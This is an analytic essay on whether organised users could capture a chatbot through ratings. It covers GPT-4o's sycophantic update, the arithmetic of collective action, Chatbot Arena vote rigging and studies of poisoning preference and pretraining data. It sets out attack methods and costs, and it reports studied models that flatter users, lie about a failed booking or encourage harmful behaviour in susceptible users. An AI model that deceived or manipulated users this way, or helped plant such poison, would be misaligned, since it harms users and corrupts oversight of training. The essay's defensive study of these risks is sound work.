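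OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains what had gone wrong. The company trains each update with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, its engineers combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, after testing them separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

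Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard sets of questions generally looked good, but none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users of this version, known inside the company as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response.

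The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it checked whether users approved of a model that OpenAI had trained partly to earn their approval. An organised group that distorted the training ratings could distort the test in the same direction, if enough of its members took part in the test.

OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as everybody had the update. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, had a milder form of the same problem. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

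OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company called it an early assessment and did not report results from training the same update without the new reward. But other evidence also suggests that the ratings contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who investigated found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Together with Meta's controlled experiment, this leaves little doubt that ordinary users' ratings can affect a widely used model, in this case one with 500 million users a week.

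But this was not capture. There is no sign that anyone organised the ratings, and users' shared liking for flattery was enough to produce this result without coordination. Admirers of GPT-4o did organise to keep the model available, but that was after the April update.

OpenAI might not notice capture as quickly as it rolled back the flattering update. The flattery affected conversations on every subject, and users could post ridiculous examples for others to recognise. If a campaign changed ChatGPT's answers about one obscure subject, few people would see them, and those who did might take a strange answer for an ordinary mistake.

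### Two per cent of users, two thirds of the ratings

Users rarely rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of records from a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. A random sample of 372 regular users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent, and rated something in 2 per cent of conversations. BlenderBot's users were more willing to give ratings, perhaps because they knew they were helping a research project. Xu and colleagues found that 31 per cent of them gave at least one.

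Some people don't know that they can give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the 78 who explained why they had not used its feedback features, about a third said they didn't know about them. Tahaei (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study done with eBay, found that the industry's feedback tools still tend to use unclear terms and to be hard to find.

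The people who rate answers are not typical users. In the 2023 survey, daily users of ChatGPT were somewhat more likely than others to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that people give feedback when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. It cites one service whose ratings suggested that 34 per cent of its answers were good. Correcting for who had rated raised the figure to 83 per cent. The corrected figure is an estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the raters to be a fair sample.

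With so few raters, an organised minority could outvote everyone else across a whole service, not just on a neglected question. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 normally rate, once each. If 20,000 others organise and each rates once, 2 per cent of users cast two thirds of the ratings. If 70 per cent of everyone else prefers answers in style A to answers in style B, and all the organisers back B, style A gets only 23 per cent of the ratings. It would have got 68.6 per cent if every user had rated.

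The same proportions are much harder to reach on a large service. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, and 2 per cent of that is 18 million people, so the difficulty of concert is again a serious obstacle. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users gave one rating each, 20,000 organisers doing the same would add only about 0.2 per cent to the total. They would have more influence on a subject that few other people rate.

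Companies can collect feedback from more users by analysing what people write after an answer. Using a language model, Nam and colleagues detected approval or frustration in about 8 per cent of programmers' turns, over 13 times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. If 8 per cent of the million users in the illustration left such signals, the 20,000 organisers would supply only about a fifth of the total, though they could write several complaints each. This kind of feedback is also harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that using it helped models with short questions but not with longer and more complex ones.

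Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) are more optimistic in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They asked two models to revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. However, an AI model judged that only 47.9 per cent of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, somebody who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a preference, not correcting a mistake.

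The researchers also looked at cases where the larger model fixed the problem only when it had the complaint. An AI judge preferred the corrected answer in just 34 per cent of these cases. A company that uses AI to decide which feedback to learn from may therefore discard good advice from honest users, leaving an organised campaign with fewer honest ratings to outweigh.

### Different answers for different users

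Outvoting also assumes that everyone gets the same result, as they do under a national law, but a chatbot can learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in a simulation before the GPT-4o episode, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

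In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but some were "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving the others sound advice. The other 98 per cent could not correct this through their ratings because they never saw it.

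Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. In another set of conversations, the chatbot learned to lie that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful examples from the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

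The users were simulated, and the researchers gave them backgrounds that the model could learn to tell apart. Larger models behaved similarly, but the simulation cannot show how often real people would reward harmful advice, or whether a company's other reward signals would prevent this behaviour.

The gameable users in the simulation were also victims rather than a faction. But Williams and colleagues point out that people could deliberately use their ratings to teach a model to behave harmfully with users who share their profile. To affect anyone else, an organised group would have to rate answers in conversations that resemble other people's.

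### Buttons that keep users apart

A chatbot's interface can make a campaign harder to organise. Cooper and Zafiroglu studied ChatGPT's feedback buttons and surveyed users. They concluded that the buttons encourage quick, individual ratings but discourage collective feedback and discussion. Users can't change a rating later. ChatGPT also words its answers differently each time, so two people who ask the same question usually rate different texts.

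This design restores some of the obstacles that Madison described, because it hides the tally and makes it harder to act in unison. Everyone who joined the campaign against *The Last of Us Part II* could give the same game a zero, but people who want to change ChatGPT have no single answer that they can all rate. They must agree on a kind of answer, and each must then get ChatGPT to produce one.

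There is no evidence that OpenAI designed the buttons to prevent organised campaigns. Cooper and Zafiroglu criticise users' isolation, arguing that it reinforces the company's power over them because they can rate individual answers but can't use the buttons to discuss what the system should be for. Madison made a similar complaint about isolated citizens in *Consolidation*. Only 11 per cent of the 152 people in the survey who had sent OpenAI written comments said they had received a reply or an update.

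The survey has limits as evidence about campaigns. The researchers recruited people through AI forums and a paid survey site, so their respondents don't represent ChatGPT's users. They also didn't test whether the buttons stop anyone from organising. OpenAI has since changed the interface, for example by sometimes asking users to choose between two answers.

Users can't talk to each other through the rating buttons, but they can on other platforms. About a fifth of the respondents had shared feedback about ChatGPT on other platforms, most often X, Facebook and Reddit. A group could use these platforms to agree on which questions to ask and which answers to reward, and post screenshots to check that everyone had understood.

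## How large must a coordinated group be to change the result?

A model learns many associations from the same set of ratings, and a group may care about only one of them. Comparing the size of the group with the total number of raters wrongly treats all the ratings as votes on a single question.

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group must be to make a model learn one association. They had in mind gig workers and other platform users who might want better treatment from the software that ranks them, but the mathematics is the same whether or not the group's aim is fair.

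### Planting a signal

Suppose freelancers post résumés on a site that uses a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to assign a skill to each résumé. Some of the freelancers form a collective, a group that changes its data according to a common plan. Each member adds a signal, in this case an unusual dash, to the text of their résumé and labels the résumé "database administrator". If the plan works, the classifier will later give that label to any résumé containing the dash.

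Hardt and colleagues define success, *S*, as the probability that this happens when somebody adds the signal to a randomly chosen person's résumé. For a classifier that always picks the likeliest label in its data, they proved that

*S* ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × *p* × Δ

Here α is the collective's share of the data, and *p* is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly those existing examples favour another label. If 75 per cent of them carry one rival label and 25 per cent carry the collective's, Δ is 0.5.

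Suppose there are 100,000 résumés and the collective supplies 1,000 of them, so α is 1 per cent. If *p* is 0.001, about 99 of the other 99,000 résumés already contain the dash, and if Δ is 0.5, the rival label leads by about 50 among those 99. Even if that lead is concentrated where it harms the collective most, it can cancel only about 50 of the collective's 1,000 examples, so the plan succeeds at least about 95 per cent of the time.

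Now suppose that a tenth of ordinary résumés, or 9,900, already contain the signal. The rival label then leads by 4,950, almost five times the size of the collective. The formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which ordinary data obstruct the collective as much as possible, and real data may obstruct it less. The collective could still win wherever few ordinary résumés resemble its own.

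### Why rare subjects are easier to capture

The formula also gives a group size that is certain to be enough. To guarantee a 90 per cent success rate, the collective needs ten times as many examples as the rival label's lead. That is about 0.5 per cent of the data when *p* is 0.001 and Δ is 0.5, and a third of the data when *p* is 0.1 and Δ is unchanged. If a million people each supplied one example, the collective would need about 5,000 members in the first case and 333,000 in the second. A smaller group might also succeed, but the formula does not guarantee it.

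*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simpler version that leaves out Δ by assuming the worst case. This version implies that a collective at least twice as large as the share of data that already contains the signal will succeed at least half the time.

For a chatbot, a subject such as the history of a small town takes the place of the dash, and a rating takes the place of the label. Then *p* is the share of ordinary ratings that concern the subject. If nine million people give one rating each, and one rating in a million concerns the town, then nine ratings concern it. With Δ at 0.5, 45 organised people would satisfy the formula.

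The figure of 45 is only illustrative, because the formula assumes a classifier that knows the exact make-up of its data. A real model may learn nothing from 45 examples among nine million. But the comparison shows why a large number of users protects common subjects much better than rare ones. Smaller groups are also more likely to stay secret. At the one-in-a-hundred chance of betrayal used earlier, a group of 45 keeps its secret nearly two times out of three.

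Campaigners who choose a rare subject will affect few people, because few will ever ask about it. A dash that nobody else uses is the easiest signal to plant, but it changes nothing for anyone else. To change the answers other people receive, a group has to choose a subject they ask about, and its ratings then have to compete with theirs.

### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a text classifier more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, training on 25,000 résumés and testing on the rest. A simulated collective inserted a small dash every 20 words in its members' résumés and changed their labels. It consistently controlled the classifier's output with fewer than 125 altered résumés, or less than 0.5 per cent of the training data.

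No other résumé contained that dash, so *p* was zero and the formula predicted that even one person would be certain to succeed. In practice it took dozens of people, which is still a very small group but confirms that the formula overestimates very small collectives' chances of success.

The collective was much weaker when it could change the text but not the labels. It then needed about 10 per cent of the résumés in the target category, or between 1 and 5 per cent of all the training data, depending on the category. Even then, it could get the classifier to include the skill among its predictions but could not reliably get it to rank the skill first.

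People who rate a chatbot's answers have some of these powers. They choose the rating, which corresponds to the label, and they write the question but not the answer. They are probably better placed than the résumé writers who couldn't change the labels, and worse placed than those who controlled everything.

When Hardt and colleagues gave random labels to part of the training data, the weaker version of the collective became much more successful, because the existing data no longer pointed firmly to another label. A group should therefore find it easiest to change a chatbot's answers where ordinary users disagree or rate carelessly. The collective did worse when the researchers trained the classifier for less time. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) found that the noise a company adds during training to protect privacy can also hinder a collective.

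### How ratings differ from labels

The discussion so far concerns classifiers. Small groups can more easily affect a reward model, because its scores move a little with every rating, while a classifier's output changes only when a new label takes the lead. Suppose 1,000 people compare two styles of answer and 600 prefer the first. Under the formula that turns scores into probabilities, the first style then scores about 0.41 points higher. If 100 campaigners join and back the second style, the gap shrinks by more than half, to about 0.18. The campaign would need more than 200 members to change a classifier's choice.

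Researchers have trained language models on planted ratings to test whether a changed score also changes what a chatbot writes.

### Members who get the plan wrong

The formula assumes every member of the collective carries out the plan perfectly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) added coordination noise to the formula, which is the effort a collective loses when members carry out the plan wrongly. Their version treats those members as a second group with data of its own.

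Members who make a mistake can do much more damage than members who don't take part. In the example with 100,000 résumés, suppose that 200 of the collective's 1,000 members fail to follow the plan. If they do nothing, the guaranteed success rate falls only from 95 to 94 per cent. But if they insert the dash and all choose the same wrong label, they can cancel out 200 of the other 800 members, and the guaranteed rate falls to 69 per cent. The real rate could be higher, since the correct examples still outnumber the wrong ones by four to one.

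Karan and colleagues then repeated the résumé experiment with simulated mistakes. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words, but some used a different character and others put the right one in arbitrary places. In some tests, these members also chose a label at random. For a collective with 0.5 per cent of the data, mistakes in both the text and the label cut the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to under 60 per cent, while mistakes in the text alone did little harm.

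A small, careful group could also do better than a larger, careless one. The training set had 20,000 résumés. A group that supplied 0.25 per cent of them, with 10 per cent of its members making mistakes, had more effect than a group that supplied 0.5 per cent, with 40 per cent making mistakes. The larger group did worse even though it supplied about 60 correct examples to the smaller group's 45, probably because its many mistakes made the pattern in the correct examples harder for the classifier to detect.

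This is a fairly direct test of one of Madison's obstacles, the difficulty of acting in unison. It suggests that the fan clubs are right to put so much effort into simple tutorials. For people rating a chatbot, the equivalent of a wrong label is a thumbs-up for the wrong kind of answer. Members can easily make this mistake because they have to judge for themselves which answers fit the plan.

The experiment provides little evidence about the other obstacles. A computer made the mistakes at random, whereas members who have all read the same confusing instructions will tend to make the same mistake. Karan and colleagues mention infiltrators as another possible source of noise but did not simulate them. By the same arithmetic, an infiltrator who deliberately gives the opposite rating would hurt a group more than a member who drops out, so a group has reason to worry about whom it recruits even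 if it has nothing to hide.

### Who would join?

Hardt and colleagues also adapted Olson's theory to their model. Let *k* be the cost of joining and *g* the share of the benefit that people get without joining. If the benefit is proportional to the success rate, joining is worthwhile only when

*S* > *k* / (1 − *g*)

If *k* is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, people have a reason to join once the success rate passes 20 per cent, and from then on the collective sustains itself. Before that, somebody has to persuade or pay the early members.

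But if outsiders get 95 per cent of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 200 per cent, which is impossible. A campaign to change a chatbot's answers for everybody is close to this case, because people who did nothing get the new answers too. It therefore has to rely on private rewards, such as the enjoyment of taking part.

### Rival groups

Competing groups may also check each other. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out when this happens to groups that alter the same training data. It depends on whether the groups use the same signal and whether they want the same label.

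Suppose four groups of 250 people replace the single collective of 1,000. If they all link the same signal to the same label, they count as one group of 1,000, even if they have never heard of each other, and the guarantee stays at about 95 per cent. If each group uses its own signal, each counts only as 250, and its guarantee is about 80 per cent. If they use the same signal but want four different labels, each faces 750 opponents and has no guarantee.

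Battiloro and colleagues simulated four groups that together controlled 40 per cent of the data. When the groups were about equal in size and wanted the same label, their guaranteed success rate averaged 97 per cent. When they wanted different labels, it was close to zero. The researchers also trained real classifiers on artificial records and US census data. The success rate was at least as high as the guarantee in 118 of 120 tests, but in over a quarter of the set-ups the guarantee was zero, which any success rate would meet.

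Groups can also interfere with each other by accident. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan and three colleagues had earlier found that another group's arrival could reduce a collective's success by up to 75 per cent. In one case, the two groups used different characters and wanted different labels, yet both did badly. Karan and colleagues suggest that the characters may have been too similar for the classifier to tell apart.

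Variety checks factions, as Madison hoped, but only where they compete over the same thing. Two political movements may well cancel each other out in ratings of answers about an election, but a group that cares about an obscure product or a minor historical dispute may have no rivals. Battiloro and colleagues point out that a group meets almost no resistance when it plants an association in a rare signal, but to remove an existing association it has to overcome everyone whose data support it. It should therefore be easier to teach a chatbot to praise an unknown brand than to stop it recommending a famous one.

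### Votes that rank AI models

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, offers a more realistic test of how many people a campaign needs. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. Arena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, although the scores produce a ranking rather than a reward signal. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a motive to cheat.

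Hiding the models' names makes concert harder, because members of a group that has agreed to support one model can't tell which answers are its. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can still identify the model from its answers. Asking a model who it is usually works, but Arena discards votes when an answer reveals the name. The researchers, who included members of Arena's team, instead collected 50 answers from each model to each of 200 prompts and trained simple programs to recognise a model by the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the programs were right more than 95 per cent of the time. Collecting the answers cost at most 440 dollars.

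The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of Arena's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes. The attacker voted only when the program recognised the target. Moving one of the top five models up or down by one to four places took between 163 and 3,756 votes. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, which is less than 0.2 per cent of all the votes in the records but nearly 7 per cent of the votes on that model. As with rare subjects, the total number of votes overstates how well the result is protected. Models near the bottom of the table had received fewer votes and were easier to move.

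Casting votes was easier than getting the target model to appear often enough, because Arena picks models more or less at random and the attacker had to ask a great many questions. Moving Claude to first place took 206,000 interactions, and the range for the top five was 10,000 to 237,000. Divided among 1,000 volunteers, 206,000 interactions come to 206 each, or under two hours' work at half a minute per interaction. A fan club could manage that if its organisers gave everyone the program. A model's owner can recognise its answers more easily than other attackers can, because it can keep a record of what the model writes or hide a mark in the text.

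### Using every vote

Min, Pang and colleagues found a way to promote a target model while wasting fewer interactions in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can affect a third. If the model just above the target loses to another model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore use every vote, choosing whichever result helps the target most.

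Min and colleagues write in their abstract that a model's rank can be raised with "only hundreds of new votes". Their votes are what Huang and colleagues call interactions, so this figure should be compared with the earlier study's tens or hundreds of thousands of interactions, not with its figure in the thousands. Min and colleagues also mostly tried to promote models from the middle of the table, starting from an average rank of 92nd, rather than to reach the top.

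The detailed results show a large but less dramatic improvement. When the attacker knew which models were answering, 5,000 votes raised the target by about five places on average, compared with one place at most when the attacker supported only the target. With 20,000 votes, the gains were ten and five places respectively. Even when the target never appeared, the method raised it by five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gains by only about one place on average, probably because those votes mostly confirmed the existing scores and did not specifically oppose the attacker.

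A more realistic simulation used 25 models, about 23,000 earlier votes and a program that had to guess which models were answering. An attacker with the full voting records gained an average of five places, and one who could see only the public scores gained three.

### Arena's defences

By January 2025 Arena already limited how fast people could vote, screened out bots and looked for malicious users. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Huang and colleagues judge such measures by how much they add to the cost of an attack, which they calculate as

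cost of accounts + cost of actions + cost of the recognition program

If Arena limits each account to 100 interactions, an attack that needs 206,000 interactions would take 2,060 accounts. Arena could also refuse to count previously used prompts. The attacker would then have to train a new recognition program for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, which would raise the cost of the same attack from $440 to about $453,000.

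But that figure applies only if a program is limited to the prompt it was trained on. Min and colleagues trained one that also recognised models from their answers to new prompts. On three models' real answers from Arena, it identified between 22 and 30 out of every 30 correctly. A rule against repeated prompts would hinder such an attacker much less.

Detecting suspicious voting has similar limits. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with the usual pattern, which exposed attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent. Attackers could avoid this by following the public ranking instead. Arena could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out, but larger alterations would make the ranking less useful to everyone else. In tests by Min and colleagues, attackers who voted normally about a fifth of the time reduced the detection rate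 to 20 per cent while losing less than 15 per cent of the gain in rank. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' earlier results also helped, but even the strictest version left the target six places higher.

Login requirements and per-account limits are most useful against one person running many accounts. They do much less against volunteers, who each already have an account. Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire real people and avoid detection.

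Arena said in a note published with the study in January 2025 that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker's votes would look much like anyone else's.

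## Can planted ratings change what a language model says?

Fake votes on Arena change a ranking but not the models. To capture a chatbot, planted ratings have to change what it writes, even for people who ask ordinary questions and have never heard of the campaign. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Andreas and colleagues tested whether a single user could do this using only prompts and ratings. The researchers, most of them at MIT, later added tests to the paper, some with much weaker results.

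### An attacker with no special access

The attacker in the study can only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as anyone with a chatbot account can. Because the attacker can't write the model's replies, Hilel and colleagues used prompts that made the model choose at random between an ordinary reply and a false or harmful one that the attacker wanted. The attacker then gave the false or harmful reply a thumbs-up, or the ordinary one a thumbs-down.

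The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single ratings and needs no separate reward model. For each rated reply, it compares the model in training with a fixed copy of the original:

*r* = log(*p*new / *p*old)

Here *p*old is the probability that the original model gives that reply to that prompt, and *p*new is the probability after training. A thumbs-up pushes *r* up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The attacker wants a random choice because if the model already gives the false reply 99 times in 100, *r* can rise only to 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to learn. If the model gives the false reply half the time, *r* can rise to 0.69. If the model gives the false reply once in a million times, the attacker will never see that reply and can't reward it.

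We can test whether planted ratings have taught a model a false statement by checking whether it favours the statement when someone else asks a normal question. Repeating the statement when the prompt supplies it shows little learning.

Hilel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. In the basic experiment they trained it on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 were planted and the rest came from a public collection of ratings. A script, rather than human users, assembled the planted examples and assigned their ratings, so the study shows how training on such ratings changes a model but not whether a company would let them into its training data.

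The planted ratings favoured false descriptions of an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model picked the false description in about 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts also included an ordinary question about the animal. The figure rose to 97 per cent when the attacker could also write the replies. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a company relying on such tests would not notice anything wrong.

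The researchers then planted four false news stories, including one that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9 per cent in a day. They varied the numbers of planted and ordinary ratings and trained 240 models for each combination, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the models chose the false news 73 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 34 per cent. (The first version of the paper gives the same 73 per cent in a sentence about increasing the planted ratings to 1,000. Both figures could be right if the effect levelled off early, but the one for 100 deserves some caution.)

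A third experiment rewarded code that skipped a security check when connecting to a cryptocurrency exchange. Insecure code then appeared in 60 per cent of the model's open-ended answers. This is the strongest result in the study because the model was writing code rather than choosing between two options.

### Choosing a false answer and giving one

The results for false facts look much weaker when the model writes its own answer. The multiple-choice tests count whichever of two statements the model gives the higher probability as its answer, and both probabilities may be tiny. Suppose a model answering an open question would write the false statement three times in a million and the accurate one twice in a million. The test would count the false statement as the model's answer, but a user would almost never see either.

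When Hilel and colleagues asked open questions, the false facts hardly appeared until planted ratings made up half of 10,000 training examples, and then in only 16 per cent of answers. On a workshop poster for the revised study, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report lower figures of 11 per cent for the invented animal and 8 per cent for the false news, both with a large amount of training data. The best multiple-choice results on the poster are 65 and 86.7 per cent.

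The scoring may also have counted too many answers as poisoned. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, with 70 per cent of the score for repeating the planted claim and 30 per cent for subtler signs of its influence. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4, so one that strongly echoed the claim's theme needed only a loose resemblance to the claim itself.

For these open-ended tests, the researchers also changed the training. They went through the data three times instead of once and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, partly to stop the model from breaking down. The two kinds of test therefore differ in training as well as in the form of the question.

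It is unclear why insecure code carried over so much better than false facts. Perhaps the secure and insecure versions of a program are nearly the same, so the attacker only has to change one detail. To tell a user that the S&P 500 has crashed, the model has to bring up a story the user may not have asked about.

Planted ratings also had much smaller effects when Hilel and colleagues replaced KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that learns from pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. They repeated the basic experiments with the same model, data and share of planted ratings.

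The revised *LLM Hypnosis* draws stronger conclusions than these numbers support. Its abstract states that the effects persist under both methods, "indicating that the vulnerability is not loss-specific", meaning it doesn't depend on the formula used in training. That is true if any effect counts, but a company choosing between KTO and DPO would care that one was far more vulnerable than the other. The abstract also describes "durable knowledge-level updates". A model that picks a false statement from a list but seldom produces it on its own has learned something, but "knowledge" probably overstates it. The experiments as described also don't show that the change is durable, because they end with a test straight after training and don't include a later round on clean data.

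The first version also claimed that a few hundred planted ratings were enough to make the model write insecure code. But the experiment it described used 2,000 planted examples, 40 per cent of the 5,000 total.

The study's findings are still important because many researchers had thought that preference training mainly changes a model's tone and manners. In the study, ratings alone made a model favour claims about an animal that doesn't exist and write worse code for someone who had not asked for it.

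### The same gap in other experiments

Researchers had planted preference data before, but usually with more control over the data than a chatbot user has. *PoisonBench* (2024), for example, introduced standard tests for attacks that insert chosen content into a model's answers or make it behave worse in general. An attacker who supplies a whole dataset can write both replies in a pair and mark either one as better.

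Even that attacker can get disappointing results. In one test, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on data in which 10 per cent of the pairs were planted. Training raised the share of planted pairs in which the model preferred the attacker's reply from 6.5 to 98.7 per cent for one model and from 1.3 to 99.6 per cent for the other. But on new prompts, the first model wrote the kind of answer the attacker wanted only 30 per cent of the time, and the second only 7 per cent.

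The paper suggests that this may be because DPO trains a model to rate one reply above another, which the model can do by making the rejected reply less likely without making the preferred one likely. That would also fit the weak DPO results in *LLM Hypnosis*. Both attacks would have looked nearly perfect to anyone who measured only the models' preferences.

The effect of false ratings also depends on whether they all point the same way. *SAFER* (2025) describes experiments that reversed up to 5 per cent of the labels in a reward model's training data. Reversing labels at random barely changed the model's judgements of safety and of ordinary conversation. In the targeted version, researchers examined the model's internals to find which comparisons affected its safety judgements. Reversing those made its safety judgements worse but left its other judgements largely intact. Random reversals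 resemble the ratings of trolls who click carelessly, so these results suggest that such trolls do little harm. A user could not copy the targeted version, which requires access to the reward model and to other people's labels.

Chatbot users can add comparisons but can't change other people's labels, which may be a real handicap for an organised group. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and others that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many of them, whereas one who can reverse existing labels may need only a small, well-chosen set.

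### Does the number of planted ratings matter, or their share?

Hilel and colleagues concluded that diluting planted ratings with honest ones helps little, contrary to the usual argument for safety in numbers. They also concluded that the absolute number of planted ratings matters more than their share.

The first version of the paper gives figures that show how far ordinary ratings dilute planted ones. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 planted ones raised how often the model chose false news from about 27 to 85 per cent, a gain of 58 points. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same number raised it from 32 to 73 per cent, a gain of 41 points. Dilution therefore weakened the attack, but not in proportion, since the planted share fell by nearly three quarters, from a third to an eleventh, while the gain fell by less than a third.

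The researchers write on the poster that ordinary ratings don't cancel the effect of the planted ones and may even help the model to generalise what it learned from them. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the ordinary ratings were about other things. A thumbs-up for a good recipe doesn't make a model less likely to repeat a story about the Federal Reserve. In Hardt and colleagues' formula, *p* was close to zero, so almost none of the ordinary ratings worked against the attacker, however many there were.

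In the experiment, the ordinary ratings diluted the planted ones even less because they came from a collection Zephyr had already trained on. The researchers chose that collection for this reason, expecting it to change the model very little. On a real service, some users would ask about the S&P 500 and rate the answers, and those ratings would oppose the false story. The finding therefore applies best to subjects that few other people rate, such as an invented animal.

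A larger study reached a similar conclusion about pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model first learns to predict words from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the pretraining data that each contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They were trying to create a backdoor, which would make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

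Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. They found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example conversations. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

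Both studies suggest that adding unrelated clean data is a poor defence. But we can't apply the figure of 250 to ratings. Someone who plants a document chooses every word of it, while someone who rates a reply provides one bit of information about text the model wrote. The trigger phrase also appears nowhere else, so no clean document contradicts it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They didn't test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, which includes preference training.

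Collecting more ratings may offer more protection under other training methods. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that, under the method it describes, an attacker who wants to have a significant effect must control a number of ratings that grows with the square root of the size of the dataset. If a company collects 100 times as many ratings, the attacker needs ten times as many, so the share required falls to a tenth. This protects the company less than Madison's requirement of a majority would, but much more than if the same number of planted ratings were enough for a dataset of any size.

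### When clean data make things worse

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named this effect after homeopathy, the pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy is supposed to make it stronger.

In their main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up another model's habits from such unrelated data, but this copy never answered in German. Next, they mixed in 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

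In the planted data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either could explain the German, and training tends to link it to the task. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provide examples of the same task without the name or the German, which makes the name the better explanation.

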